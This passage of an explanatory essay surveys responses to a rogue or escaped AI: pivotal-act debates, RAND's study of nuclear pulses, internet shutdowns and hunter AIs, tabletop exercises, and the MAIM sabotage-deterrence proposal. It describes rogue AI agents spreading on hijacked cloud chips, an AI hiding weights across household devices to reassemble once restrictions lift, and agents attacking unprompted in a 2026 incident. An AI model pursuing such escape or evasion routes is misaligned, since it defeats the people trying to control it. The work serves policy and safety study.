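In the follow-up post, Critch argues that a pivotal process would be safer because change would come gradually, with no single step transforming the whole world. It also wouldn't require any laboratory to have staff prepared to overpower everyone else. He concedes that this involves many difficult coordination problems and does not predict that humanity will solve them.

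The most forceful response to the first post concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Governments had plenty of ideas for regulating this research and had seen frightening demonstrations of what it could do, but they had not banned it. The commenter thought AI would be even harder to ban, because it is far more profitable and because its central problems are hard to notice, whereas everyone understands why plagues are frightening. About a year later, he conceded that he should lose some credit for this prediction because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, but there was still no ban and he did not expect one.

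The analogy may also understate how threatened governments would feel. Another commenter pointed out that a convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government would alarm states more than research on viruses does. But an impressive demonstration also attracts investors and may make governments want the technology for themselves.

Critch's critics also complained that he had listed the downsides of aiming for a unilateral act without comparing them with the chance that a multilateral effort would fail. One estimated that a single actor would be orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for rivals' reactions. The critic gave no calculation, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with how unlikely Yudkowsky himself thinks it is that anyone will have a suitable AI.

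Yudkowsky called Critch's proposal for emergency hardware-destroying equipment "obviously impossible in real life" and challenged him to get gain-of-function research banned first. In response to the follow-up post, he asked who would control the worldwide network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that Critch had described, how its operators would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs because it makes clear how frightening such plans are, whereas a vague plan only sounds less frightening.

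This is a fair criticism of that example, since a network able to destroy equipment anywhere would be a powerful weapon no matter who installed it. It is less persuasive against pivotal processes in general, because when many institutions are involved, some can object, correct mistakes or refuse to take part. This can cause delay, but it is also a protection.

One commenter proposed combining the two approaches by having a research group develop safe AGI, try to persuade governments to act, and keep a unilateral shutdown in reserve. The commenter saw that this could easily turn back into the original plan, because the group would decide for itself when persuasion had failed. Rivals who knew about the reserve plan would also have the reasons for fear that Critch described.

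### After the chips have melted

If someone melted every GPU, the effect on agents already running would depend on their hardware. The Hugging Face attackers, which ran on OpenAI's machines, would presumably have stopped. Agents running on other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, might survive if only GPUs were melted.

A trained model can also run on ordinary processors, though slowly. To produce each token with Mistral Large 4, a processor would have to read the model's 49 billion active parameters, or about 49 gigabytes, from memory. A large server that can hold the whole model in memory and read 400 gigabytes a second could produce about eight tokens a second. That is slow for an agent, but fast enough to send emails or run commands.

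Destroying the world's AI chips would do much more to prevent training, at least until somebody made new ones. One of Critch's commenters asked what the successful team should do next. Every government would regard it as an enemy, attack it, and then rebuild the chip factories in a more hostile world. To prevent that, the team would need an AI able to defeat every country's military, and would then have to replace the world's governments or win them over. An AI that could do all this safely might be no easier to build than a fully aligned one.

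Another commenter agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be a pivotal act, and said the nanomachines would have to remain in the environment, destroy new GPUs and be very hard to eradicate. The first commenter doubted that this would work either, because engineers could design chips that the machines did not recognize as GPUs.

A cruder version would attack only the factories. *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* includes a dispute over whether gaining ten years this way would count as pivotal. For someone who expects AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten years is five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. But existing chips would keep working, so agents could keep running and developers could still train models. The ten years would be useful only if the remaining chips were too few to produce a dangerous system and researchers could still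 work on alignment after a nuclear attack.

Even if a project stopped all its outside rivals, it might gain little time, because people inside the project could start competing with one another. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes a scenario in which a limited AI has removed every external threat and given a group of enhanced humans unlimited time to plan a more powerful AI. The newest members realize that their enhancement has changed their values. Because the others might vote to exclude them if they found out, the newest members persuade everyone to launch early, with a design that may contain a serious flaw.

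The details are contrived, as the author more or less admits, but the same post describes a more ordinary case. A population needs a two-thirds majority to launch its final AI, and the faction that has enough votes is shrinking every year. It can launch now, before anyone fully understands the design, or wait and lose the power to decide. A commenter objected that a pivotal act must, by definition, provide ample time. That settles what the term means, but a team that had taken control would still have to manage its own internal politics.

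A failed attempt would probably be worse than a failed agreement. If the AI were misaligned, the attempt could cause the extinction it was supposed to prevent. If the AI were aligned but missed some of the chips, the surviving projects would know they were under attack and hurry to finish. And if the team had misjudged the danger, it would have needlessly destroyed much of the world's computing power.

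### Objections to the term itself

Some researchers would prefer to stop talking about pivotal acts. They argue that the term divides actions into those that save the world and those that hardly matter, and so encourages people to look for heroic plans. People generally make complex systems safe without such plans. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely, but most of a nuclear plant's safety comes from layers of protection that keep small failures from spreading.

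Defenders reply that AGI is too different from nuclear plants for this to be a reliable guide. They say that many vague plans sound helpful but may not end the danger even when combined, and that asking for a pivotal act forces people to explain how the danger would end.

That question is worth asking, but the answer does not have to be a single act. Ten measures might each reduce the danger slightly and together reduce it enough, but someone looking only for decisive acts would reject all ten. Relying on small measures also has a risk, so somebody has to check that together they are enough. *Success without dignity* addresses the same problem, how to keep anyone from deploying a dangerous system, but does not use the language of pivotal acts.

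### From pivotal acts to a treaty

*AGI Ruin* had already outlined another answer. Yudkowsky wrote that if the powerful actors all held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he mentioned this as an exception and went on to discuss what an AI would have to do. In a March 2023 essay for Time magazine, he called for such a halt himself. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and the closure of large GPU clusters.

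Pessimism about alignment was a major reason for the change. If nobody can align even a limited AI in time, step 4 fails, and anyone who still accepts the first three steps has to find a way to stop AI development without using AI. One defender of pivotal acts, who had favored using aligned AI to create digital human minds, later reported changing course because alignment no longer looked tractable enough to rely on. The new proposal was for humanity to stop AI development, negotiate bans on dangerous technology and work on enhancing human abilities until a later generation could handle the problem better.

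MIRI now argues for an international halt and has drafted an agreement to bring one about. It is now closer to Critch on who should act, though it wants governments to go much further than the regulation he described. Its approach also depends on the kind of political cooperation that Yudkowsky's original argument dismissed as inadequate.

A halt would still need enforcement. In the Time essay, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. Barnett's more recent paper for MIRI also allows for the threat of force.

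Yudkowsky rejects violence by individuals against AI companies or their staff. By his argument it would also be futile, because stopping one company leaves the others free to build the same system a few months later. Only states acting together could stop them all. A treaty would also specify in advance what would lead to a strike, so a government could avoid one by complying, whereas the targets of a secret pivotal act would get no warning.

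That defense works best for countries that have signed the agreement. Yudkowsky's essay also covered countries that had not signed, and so had not accepted the limits or the penalties. An airstrike on one of them would be coercion much like the kind Critch objected to, although governments would carry it out openly, not a laboratory in secret. It could also start a war with a nuclear-armed state.

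## Nuclear pulse, internet shutdown and counter-AI: RAND's study of last resorts

The United States already has nuclear weapons that could damage electronics over large areas, whereas nobody can yet build nanomachines that melt chips. In a November 2025 study for RAND, Vermeer examined three options for stopping a rogue AI: using these weapons, shutting down the internet, and releasing AI tools to fight it. He had noticed that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" (quoted in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) without considering whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

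He looked only at measures that could have worldwide effects and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed a globally distributed AI that can survive without human maintainers and threatens both the US government and people on a large scale.

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents came close to this. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, says an AI could begin by running itself on a cloud company's chips, either paying for them or using a customer's account without the customer noticing. It could then hack or buy more.

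### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. The pulse has three components. E1 is very fast, the second is weaker and resembles lightning, and E3 is slow and can wreck power transmission equipment. Vermeer focuses on E1 because it does the most damage to electronics.

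E1 can reach about 50,000 volts per meter, and beyond a certain size a larger bomb hardly increases it. A field that strong would induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, which could be enough to destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field by a factor of ten (20 decibels), which would reduce the voltage in the same antenna to about 50. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is the most vulnerable. An attack would therefore tend to spare the chips inside a solidly built data center and damage the power grid that everyone depends on.

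Vermeer argues that a pulse would be a viable weapon against a rogue AI only if four assumptions all held:

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the equipment that the AI depends on.
2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads, and the means to deliver them to the right places.
3. The attack would set the AI back more than it set back people's efforts to survive and fight.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

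He considers the damage impossible to predict because it depends on how each building shields its contents, how each device is designed and which way its wires run. Only an actual nuclear pulse could show how much damage it would do. Even if the chips survived, the AI might lose power, although large data centers usually have backup generators.

The number of warheads depends on how much land needs a strong field. To produce fields near the peak, a warhead generally has to explode less than 100 kilometers up. It would then affect more than a million square kilometers, but the field would exceed 75 percent of the peak over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. For a tenth of the world's land, the calculation is:

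150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150 detonations

Covering all the world's land at the same rate would take 1,500. Vermeer assumes the United States could find enough weapons for a limited set of targets, such as all of one country's data centers. Detonations would also have to be spaced out, because each one ionizes the atmosphere, which takes an unknown time to recover. The delay would give the AI and other governments a chance to react.

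The third assumption could be wrong even if the pulse worked as intended. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover, while people would have lost the computers, telephones and electricity they needed to fight it.

Retaliation may be the most serious problem. Vermeer writes that other countries could not tell such an attack from a preemptive nuclear strike, and that even US partners might respond in kind. The United States could try to explain its intentions beforehand, but if it had to convince Russia and China first, it could no longer act alone or immediately.

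A good explanation might not be enough either. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* considers nuclear pulses as a weapon against an enemy's military AI. It finds that escalation would depend on effects on the ground, such as physical damage and casualties, not on whether AI was involved. A government whose hospitals had lost power would probably judge the attack by the outage rather than the explanation.

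Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold. If the authorities knew which data centers the AI was using, they could do less harm by cutting the power to them. If they did not know, they would have to cover so much territory that the attack might be worse than the AI.

### Shutting down the internet

The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep existing copies from coordinating. A shutdown would end an attack that agents were directing remotely, but a copy already installed on a group of hijacked chips would keep running.

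Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the internet, and a government could combine them. One is to interfere with routing. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separate networks, and each uses the border gateway protocol to announce to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can reach. A small group of backbone companies, called Tier 1 providers, carries traffic between the other networks. If every Tier 1 provider withdrew its announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable.

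Shutting down the internet this way would require the US government to control nearly all the Tier 1 providers at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. If it coerced only the American ones, it might cut the United States off from everyone else. Automatic monitoring would probably treat the withdrawal as a fault and start to reverse it. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller or private networks.

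A government could instead attack the certificates that prove routing announcements are genuine, because five regional registries run the top level of that system. Revoking a provider's certificate would cause networks that check certificates to reject its routes. However, few networks check them. In a 2022 survey of organizations interested in routing security, only 15 percent had even reviewed or tested a trial version of the relevant protocol.

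Another way is to disable the domain name system, which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Thirteen root servers are at the top of this system, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organizations operate them. Nine are headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the easiest part of the internet for the US government to shut down.

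It might also achieve the least. Many other servers hold copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find websites. But Vermeer calls the domain name system a solution to a human problem, and an AI could store the numerical addresses in advance and use them directly.

The remaining method is to break the physical connections. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables that have been laid or planned. Traffic is unevenly distributed, and by one estimate, 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer believes disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

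But the internet has too many alternative paths for anyone to cut them all. Closing every exchange point would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement among governments. Traffic could still travel within countries, by satellite, or over large technology companies' private cables. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available.

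Gruetzemacher (2026), a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, replies in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a shutdown need not be complete to disrupt an AI, although he expects the AI would probably keep spreading. By a rough calculation, if damage to the network slowed a connection from 100 megabits per second to 1, copying a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take 97 days instead of 23 hours. But short messages would still arrive almost at once, so a partial shutdown would hinder copying much more than coordination.

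Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm, because industrial control systems, banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all depend on it. Gulf News reports that in 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world. The internet kept working during that outage, so a shutdown would presumably do much more harm. People would also have to organize the search for the AI without the internet.

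It is unclear how long they would have to manage without it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from neutralizing it, and warns that if the AI has only been contained, restoring the network will bring back the original threat. An AI could prepare for this by splitting its weights among many household devices and leaving behind a small program to monitor the news. The program would reassemble the model when it found reports that governments were lifting the restrictions. Gruetzemacher admits that a model spread out like this might need too much computation and run very slowly. Still, he thinks the only surefire defense is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, though replacing the affected computers and network equipment would come close.

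### AI tools against a rogue AI

The third option would use other AI systems to deprive the rogue AI of computing power or delete it. Vermeer calls these systems tools because they would be narrow models with little or no ability to act independently.

Digital vermin, an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations. Criminals already do something similar with malware that hijacks other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The vermin would not need to identify the rogue AI to deprive it of computing power, but they would also take that power from everyone else.

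To succeed, the vermin would have to break into new systems and keep modifying themselves faster than the rogue AI could remove them, and Vermeer is unsure that they could. People would want a kill switch to remove the vermin afterward, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as optional, because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up later. Without it, people might defeat the AI but be left with a permanent infestation.

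A hunter/killer AI would search infected machines for the rogue AI and delete it. It would need the same skill at breaking into computers, the ability to defeat an opponent that adapts, and reliable human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two are incompatible, because restrictions that keep the hunter under control might also make it lose. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem with pivotal acts, that an AI powerful enough to carry one out may be too powerful to trust. A hunter that chose its own targets and outwitted another AI would hardly be a narrow tool.

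The hunter might have more computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI would have only the machines it had stolen. Vermeer thinks this could make up for the restrictions, if more computing power makes an AI more capable. The advantage would be much smaller if the rogue AI had already taken over large data centers.

RAND's study rates counter-AI tools as more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but they are the most speculative of the three options. If an AI built to hunt the rogue one escaped control, there would be two rogue AIs to deal with. Even if the hunt succeeded, any developer could still train another dangerous model.

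### The order of use and the options left out

Vermeer proposes combining the options in layers. Counter-AI tools would attack the rogue AI first, an internet shutdown would then restrict what was left of it, and a nuclear pulse would be the last resort. He acknowledges that even all three together might not be enough.

Gruetzemacher would disconnect the rogue AI before sending another AI to hunt it, because hunting does not immediately cut the rogue AI off from the networks and chips it needs. The rogue AI could keep spreading during a hunt, but the hunter can't travel through a network that has already been shut down. Governments might disconnect one region at a time and release the hunter inside it, but they would have to keep each cleaned region isolated until they had finished the others. A nuclear pulse could also disable the data centers running the hunter.

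Vermeer draws three conclusions:

- Existing technical tools would probably not work reliably against a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide.
- Governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, since countries that had already agreed on what to do could respond quickly at home without resorting to drastic global measures.
- With no dependable remedy available, preventing such a crisis is essential.

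Some groundwork for coordination has started. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran simulated AI crises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). Germany and the Netherlands matter for any internet shutdown because they host major exchange points, in Frankfurt and Amsterdam.

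Vermeer's findings are bleak partly because of the measures he chose to study. A measure that has to work everywhere, immediately and without anyone else's help will usually be either very destructive or easy to evade. He left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to a data center, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He also excluded microwave weapons and strikes on power or computing facilities, which he thought would be hard to carry out worldwide. He says the local and nontechnical measures are probably critical to an overall strategy, so his paper is not evidence that they would fail.

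Gruetzemacher's framework includes some of these measures in its three levels of response. The lowest level goes no further than disrupting a single data center, the middle one includes shutting down groups of data centers or parts of the network, and the highest, where he places nuclear pulses, shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity. He would generally use a measure only when the expected damage from the AI was about as great as the damage the measure would do.

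This rule implies that preparation can make a response more credible. A country with backup power and stores of food and medicine would suffer less from a shutdown, so its leaders could justify ordering one sooner. Gruetzemacher believes such preparations are politically easier than slowing AI development. They would also be useful in other disasters, so less would be wasted if no rogue AI ever appeared.

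### Finding out who attacked

All these plans assume that the government knows it is dealing with a rogue AI. Vermeer also helped test what happens when it does not know. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior US national security officials and had to agree on advice for the president.

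In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks in other countries. The players do not know who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

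The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond forcefully, to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

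The players saw these responses as incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help secure the world's networks. If the United States wrongly blamed China, it would lose the partner it most needed and might start a war while the AI continued to spread. If it mistook a Chinese attack for a rogue AI, it might share details of its defenses with China.

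Attributing an AI attack means finding out whose AI it was and whether anybody ordered it to attack. The players wanted a way to do both. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were OpenAI's, but nobody had ordered the attack. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company and attacked an American power grid, investigators could have correctly traced them to China and still been wrong to conclude that anyone there had ordered the attack.

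The exercise cannot show what a real government would do. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The designers withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players how they would handle the uncertainty, so attribution unsurprisingly dominated the discussion. The players' difficulty in reconciling the possible responses is more informative. In the second half, the players did not have to make the hardest decision, because the organizers told them that the culprit was a rogue AI.

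Later games suggest that a response to a real crisis might come too late. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series included seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploited public anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond.

The Robot Insurgency players looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government could do most of this on its own territory. Disabling networks abroad or releasing a hunter AI into foreign computers would be much riskier, because other countries might reasonably take either for an American attack.

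A nuclear pulse would require the most certainty. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone takes such a severe measure, and he doubts that a government could obtain it quickly. Yet Smith and colleagues' players discussed striking back at the rogue AI in ways that ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many of them thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

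In all four sessions, players wanted a private channel to the Chinese government, set up in advance, so that each side would already understand the danger and know whom to call. In one session, they also realized that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, so they would need a separate, secure way to make the call.

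## Sabotaging a rival's AI project: the deterrence proposal of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang

Vermeer's measures are for an AI that has already spread around the world. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments act earlier, by threatening to sabotage a dangerous project while it still depends on data centers that rivals can find. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

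Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The three believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and want governments to preserve the arrangement and make it more predictable.

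A rival has two reasons to intervene. If the leading state keeps control of its superintelligence, it could dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI could threaten every country. The rival does not have to decide which is more likely, because either would justify stopping the project.

### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival's project to learn what it is building and where.
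2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the weights or the training process, so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling system or power supply.
4. Armed forces strike data centers or the power plants that supply them. The authors think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. The attacking state threatens targets unrelated to AI, or widens the conflict.

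Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists harsher possibilities, including the assassination of leading researchers and nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.

The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define as fully autonomous AI research and development, rather than research in which AI assists people. They expect that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. People would also have little oversight of AI systems designing their own successors, so a recursion is a likely way to lose control.

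For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see and attack each other's AI projects, and know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to discuss those limits and to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only serve customers. They would put data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and have governments avoid fortifying them heavily. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defenses against nuclear missiles.

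### Keeping chips and weights from rogue actors

Threats of sabotage do little to deter terrorists or criminals, who have no large data centers to lose. The paper instead proposes nonproliferation to keep them from getting dangerous AI. Governments would treat advanced chips much like the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, tracking their location from the factory onward and disrupting smuggling. Developers would protect their model weights from theft.

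Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also worry about what they call unleashed AI agents. One person with a capable model and no safeguards could tell it to survive and spread. Tighter security around model weights would make this harder. It would also obstruct a model that tried to copy itself out, since a restriction on large transfers from a server applies to the model as well as to a thief. Checking the location of chips would help less, because a hijacked chip is still where its owner installed it and its reported location would look normal.

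Deterrence and nonproliferation require different levels of security. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue level 5 cybersecurity, the highest standard, because weaker protection lets rivals see what a project is doing and attack it without missiles. Laboratories would then have to keep out criminals but remain vulnerable to the best foreign intelligence agencies. An AI that could hack as well as those agencies might escape through the same weaknesses.

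### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable and doubt that MAIM shares them:

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves gradually, so a state can advance in small steps |
| Warning | Governments can see missiles coming | Research may be hidden, and its danger is hard to judge |
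| Attribution | Governments know who attacked | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| Ability to respond | Weapons very likely survive a first strike | Unknown |
| Effect of the response | Devastation is almost certain | The project may recover or move |
| Control | Weapons do not launch themselves | An AI might escape |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Governments have not yet accepted any |

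Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this comparison rests on the wrong test. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it becomes dangerous, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. The saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim would not know who was responsible.

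The point about attribution is only partly convincing. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if talks fail, an early, limited attack can itself serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the rival has to realize that it was attacked, and preferably by whom and why. Covert sabotage that looks like a failed training run would delay the project but wouldn't serve as a warning.

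In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence by relying on prevention rather than retaliation. In his view, the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from attacking first, while MAIM makes attacking first a standing policy. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja claim less for MAIM than for MAD, since they want it to last only some years, until states can replace it with something they can verify.

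### Whether rivals would see the project in time

For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to detect a stage of AI progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent smarter systems, an assumption that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) singles out. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that intelligence agencies could reliably recognize such a stage. He points out that chips, computing power and data centers are easiest to count but may not reveal improvements in algorithms, model design or the use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model that cost much less than its American rivals.

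Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary national cloud service, or it might overlook a new model design and let China gain an overwhelming lead. Each government would also have reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it. Spying could make matters worse, because an agency that can monitor a rival's project can probably steal from it too.

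False alarms could outnumber real ones even if the intelligence were good. Suppose one of twenty large projects is attempting a recursion, and an agency has a 90 percent chance of detecting it and a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the other nineteen. On average, the agency would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds would be false. Inspections could improve these odds, but rivals would have to agree to them.

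David Abecassis, one of the critics Hendrycks and Khoja answer, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could set an earlier limit if it were faster. An earlier limit would give more warning, but it would also cover more ordinary research and so produce more false alarms.

They also deny that deterrence needs an exact limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but a shift to autonomous AI research could be harder to identify than a power cut. A laboratory could hand its research over to AI one task at a time, and its own managers might disagree about when the process had become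 fully autonomous.

### Research spread over many sites

Hendrycks and Khoja think a frontier project is hard to conceal or protect because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that give off too much heat to put underground easily. Arnold, writing a month earlier, was more concerned about the number of places to watch. He notes that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and that intelligence agencies would have to monitor them all. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help once development becomes less centralized. Arnold objects that this technology does not exist and might arrive too late.

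The AI agents doing the research might be quite easy to disperse. Suppose 10,000 agents each produce 50 tokens a second, and each token takes 10¹¹ operations. Together they would need 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 125 chips would be enough. Even if the agents needed a hundred times as much computation, a state could divide the 12,500 chips among many buildings, because separate agents do not need especially fast connections.

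The agents would also have to run experiments and train their successors, which would probably take much more hardware and be easier to notice. Distributed training could hide some of this work too, but it would cost more. A saboteur would therefore do better to target this work than to look for every agent, but it might not find the work until after the recursion had started.

### How much delay sabotage would buy

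Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere. A developer that has kept copies of its code and weights loses mainly hardware and time. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, so replacing the chips might take longer than repairing the building. Nobody has published a test of how long either would take.

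Even a short delay could preserve the balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. At that distance, an attack that delayed the leading American project by six months would let China catch up. The delay would do less to prevent a rogue AI, because China might then start a recursion of its own. It would reduce that danger only if both countries stopped, or if researchers used the time to make the next system safer.

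Covert tampering may even add to the danger. A saboteur who corrupts a model's training data cannot be sure of producing a weaker model, and might produce one that is just as capable but less predictable. Delaney suggests that the US military might also stop trusting an American model with sensitive work if China inserted hidden malicious code into it, or merely claimed to have done so.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

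Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as it would in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

Simple algebra shows the force of this objection. Let *V* be what a state gains if its project succeeds, *C* what it loses if saboteurs stop the project, both compared with giving up voluntarily, and *s* the chance that sabotage succeeds. The state does better on average by continuing when:

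(1 − *s*)*V* > *sC*, or *s* < *V* / (*V* + *C*)

If *C* is a tenth of *V*, sabotage must succeed more than 91 percent of the time to deter the state. If the two are equal, it must succeed more than 50 percent of the time. The model leaves out the cost of the project and any preference for caution, but it shows why deterrence requires that a state be considerably worse off after an attack than if it had given up the project.

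Rivals could increase *C* by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but this would also increase the risk of war. A better way is to forbid only the most dangerous activity. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie threats to the recursion, so a state that avoided it could keep its data centers and continue ordinary AI work. It would lose the data centers only if it ignored the warning. They add that even a determined state would have to spend money protecting its project, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

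### Whether the threat would start a war

An attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they think a missile strike on a data center would probably be even more dangerous. China might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that view by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centers and concealing its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits.

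Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. That would be an obstacle to destroying a whole industry, but stopping one project might only require disabling a few large sites, perhaps by hacking. The lower steps of the escalation ladder are therefore more believable than the higher ones, though they are also easier for a rival to recover from.

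Hendrycks and Khoja say their critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that without agreed steps and communication, frightened states would attack anyway, and with less warning. Their argument depends on governments believing that superintelligence would let a rival dominate them. Mazarr sees little sign that American or Chinese officials currently believe this. He expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no moment at which one country gains absolute power. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The nuclear power could disperse its weapons, use decoys and disconnect its command systems from networks.

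Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly feared losing its nuclear deterrent might attack. Public threats of sabotage could make that fear more common, although talks about what the limits are might reduce it.

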